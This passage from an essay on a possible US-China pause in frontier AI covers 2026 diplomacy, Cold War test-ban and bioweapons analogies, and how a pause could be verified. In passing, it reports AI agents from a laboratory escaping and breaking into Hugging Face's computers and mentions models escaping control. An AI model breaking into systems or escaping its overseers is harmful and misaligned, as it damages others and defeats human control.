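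Zhipu deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, and delayed only the release, so it was not matching American restraint in training. It also acted before the September calls for a slowdown. At most, American restraint may have set an example of how to release a dangerous model, which is easier to copy than a pause in building one.

### Whether Chinese developers want the same thing

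The heads of several Chinese developers say they are trying to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The leading Chinese companies therefore appear to have the same technical goal as the American ones.

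The Chinese government's goal looks different. Its published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and its diplomats talk about sharing the technology. A government that wants better factories and hospitals loses little if frontier models improve more slowly, and it might accept a limit that doesn't affect existing models. This gives some reason to hope for an agreement between governments, but less reason to expect the companies to slow down on their own.

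Zhipu and Moonshot seem most likely to carry on as before during an American pause, unless Beijing orders otherwise. A company that wants to build AGI would still want to, and one that mainly wants customers could win some while OpenAI and Anthropic paused. A pause would reduce the Chinese government's sense of urgency more than the companies', because officials who fear American dominance could relax a little if they saw that America had really stopped.

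### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI, but they have not discussed slowing its development. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

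On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi's public remarks that day about human control sounded more cooperative. After the summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement kept the ordinary term.

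If agents from an American laboratory escaped and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked. A prompt warning through the channel could stop them from retaliating. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

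American officials soon set limits on the talks. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down joint safety work and announced the voluntary accord with American companies. China takes almost the opposite position. Its Foreign Ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

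By November, the agenda had grown slightly. Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The arrangement still contained no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would be a wider promise than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese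 account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention the new agreement and includes only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US government had moved to tighten its chip controls, including on the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

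Xi's words commit China to very little, so they are weak evidence that China would join a pause. But Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is also untested, because his government has not publicly offered to pause with them. After Shenzhen, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard this would have little reason to expect the United States to match Chinese restraint.

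### The nuclear test moratorium

In two well-documented Cold War cases, a great power held back while its rival was free to continue. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States and Britain to follow. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping at such a convenient moment, so its announcement did not persuade the United States to stop. The Americans went ahead with 35 explosions in the Pacific, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

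A more serious halt followed within months. In August, scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. After the last two Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty. Public fear of radioactive fallout gave them a reason to stop, and the ability to detect large tests from a distance made stopping less risky.

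The moratorium ended as political tensions rose. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, and a crisis over Berlin followed in 1961. At the end of August, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. Its scientists had been preparing in secret since at least July, and in October they tested the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States carried out small underground tests within two weeks but took until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. President Kennedy said he had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

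The nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959, three in 1960 and 178 in 1962, so the moratorium only postponed some tests. But it also kept negotiations going, and restraint worked better the next time. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to permit.

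Supporters of an AI pause can fairly say that bitter enemies stopped nuclear testing together for years, and that a conditional offer got a better response than a gesture timed to suit the country making it. Opponents can fairly reply that a halt without inspections gave an advantage to the side that secretly prepared to end it. The moratorium stopped tests but not weapons development, and American laboratories even continued secret experiments whose nuclear yield was too small to detect.

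An AI developer could break a pause without doing anything as visible as exploding a bomb. Nuclear tests also earned no money, so no company lost customers during the test moratorium. An AI pause might be safer in one respect, because a developer that kept its chips and staff could restart training within days or weeks of learning that a rival had cheated, whereas the American laboratories of 1961 needed months to prepare a full test series.

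### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever the Soviet Union did. Nixon's advisers thought such weapons added little to the military strength of a country that already had nuclear ones. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

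Publicly, the Soviet Union answered restraint with restraint. It had insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, but it dropped this condition in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention banned developing and possessing biological weapons but included no inspections. The American decision made an agreement much easier, though it was not the only cause, since Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968.

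The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. It soon set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

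The American renunciation of biological weapons probably did not cause the Soviet build-up. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and leading Soviet scientists were pressing for money to catch up in genetic engineering. But the renunciation did not prevent the build-up, partly because many Soviet officials didn't believe it. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States encouraged the build-up by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

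People who oppose a one-sided AI pause can fairly point out that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then cheated for about 20 years. People who favour a pause can reply that the United States was still right to give up biological weapons, because it lost little military power, avoided accidents, and helped establish a ban that most countries have kept. Stopping was in its interest even if no other country followed, and the same would be true for an AI developer that believed its next model would probably escape control.

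The comparison with biological weapons fails for anyone who expects advanced AI to determine who holds power. Nixon gave up weapons his generals could do without, and he kept a nuclear arsenal for protection. An American government that gave up the most capable AI would have no comparable protection if China built it. A secret AI programme would also be harder to hide than the Soviet Biopreparat programme, whose laboratories looked much like vaccine factories and did not need enormous amounts of electricity. The deaths in Sverdlovsk are still relevant to AI, since a secret programme can cause a disaster even if nobody uses what it makes.

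### What a state would need to see

To trust an AI pause, a government would need to observe the large data centres, the chips in them and what the chips are doing, each of which is harder to check than the one before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement covers all three through declared sites and inspections.

| What to observe | How | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
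| Large data centres | Satellite pictures, power lines, cooling equipment and heat | Smaller sites, and computers inside ordinary factories or military bases |
| Chips | Records from chip factories, sales records and counts at declared sites | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and undeclared domestic production |
| Training runs | Inspectors, cameras, and records of power use and of traffic between chips | Training disguised as ordinary use, and research on better methods |

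Large sites are fairly easy to find. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 100,000 would need about five months for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025. Ten thousand chips would draw only 14 megawatts, which a factory might use, but would take four years to complete the same run.

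A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips therefore couldn't keep up with a frontier developer working at full speed. During a pause it wouldn't need to, and its scientists could keep looking for better algorithms. If these kept cutting the computation needed by two thirds a year, then after two years the hidden chips could match the original run in a little over five months. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites as the pause went on.

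Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its owner is training a model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so from outside it looks a lot like serving customers, as does using an existing model to automate AI research. An inspector would need access to the software, or at least trustworthy records from the chips, but companies and armies have secrets they would want to keep out of those records. A slowdown would be even harder to verify than a full stop.

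Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they catch serious ones in time. Suppose the United States and China both stop scaling while the United States is eight months ahead, and one of them secretly starts again. If China cheats and the Americans take three months to discover it, the United States is still about five months ahead, but if the United States cheats for three months before the Chinese discover it, China is 11 months behind. Because China has no lead to make up for late detection, it might reasonably ask for stricter inspections than the United States does.

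On the other hand, Chinese officials can learn more about American developers than American officials can about Chinese ones. American companies that sell shares must report to investors, their employees criticise them in public, and journalists investigate them freely. If every American developer stopped, China would probably find out fairly soon whether the pause was real. The United States would have more trouble telling which of the three responses China had chosen, particularly if Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights.

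An American company can keep a model secret for months if it uses the model only internally. The outside evaluators at Anthropic could help, but Anthropic controls much of what they publish, and a Chinese official has no particular reason to trust them. An exchange of testing methods, which Bessent has said he expects, would at least give the two countries a common way to measure capabilities. Neither government has agreed to let the other's experts into its developers' data centres.
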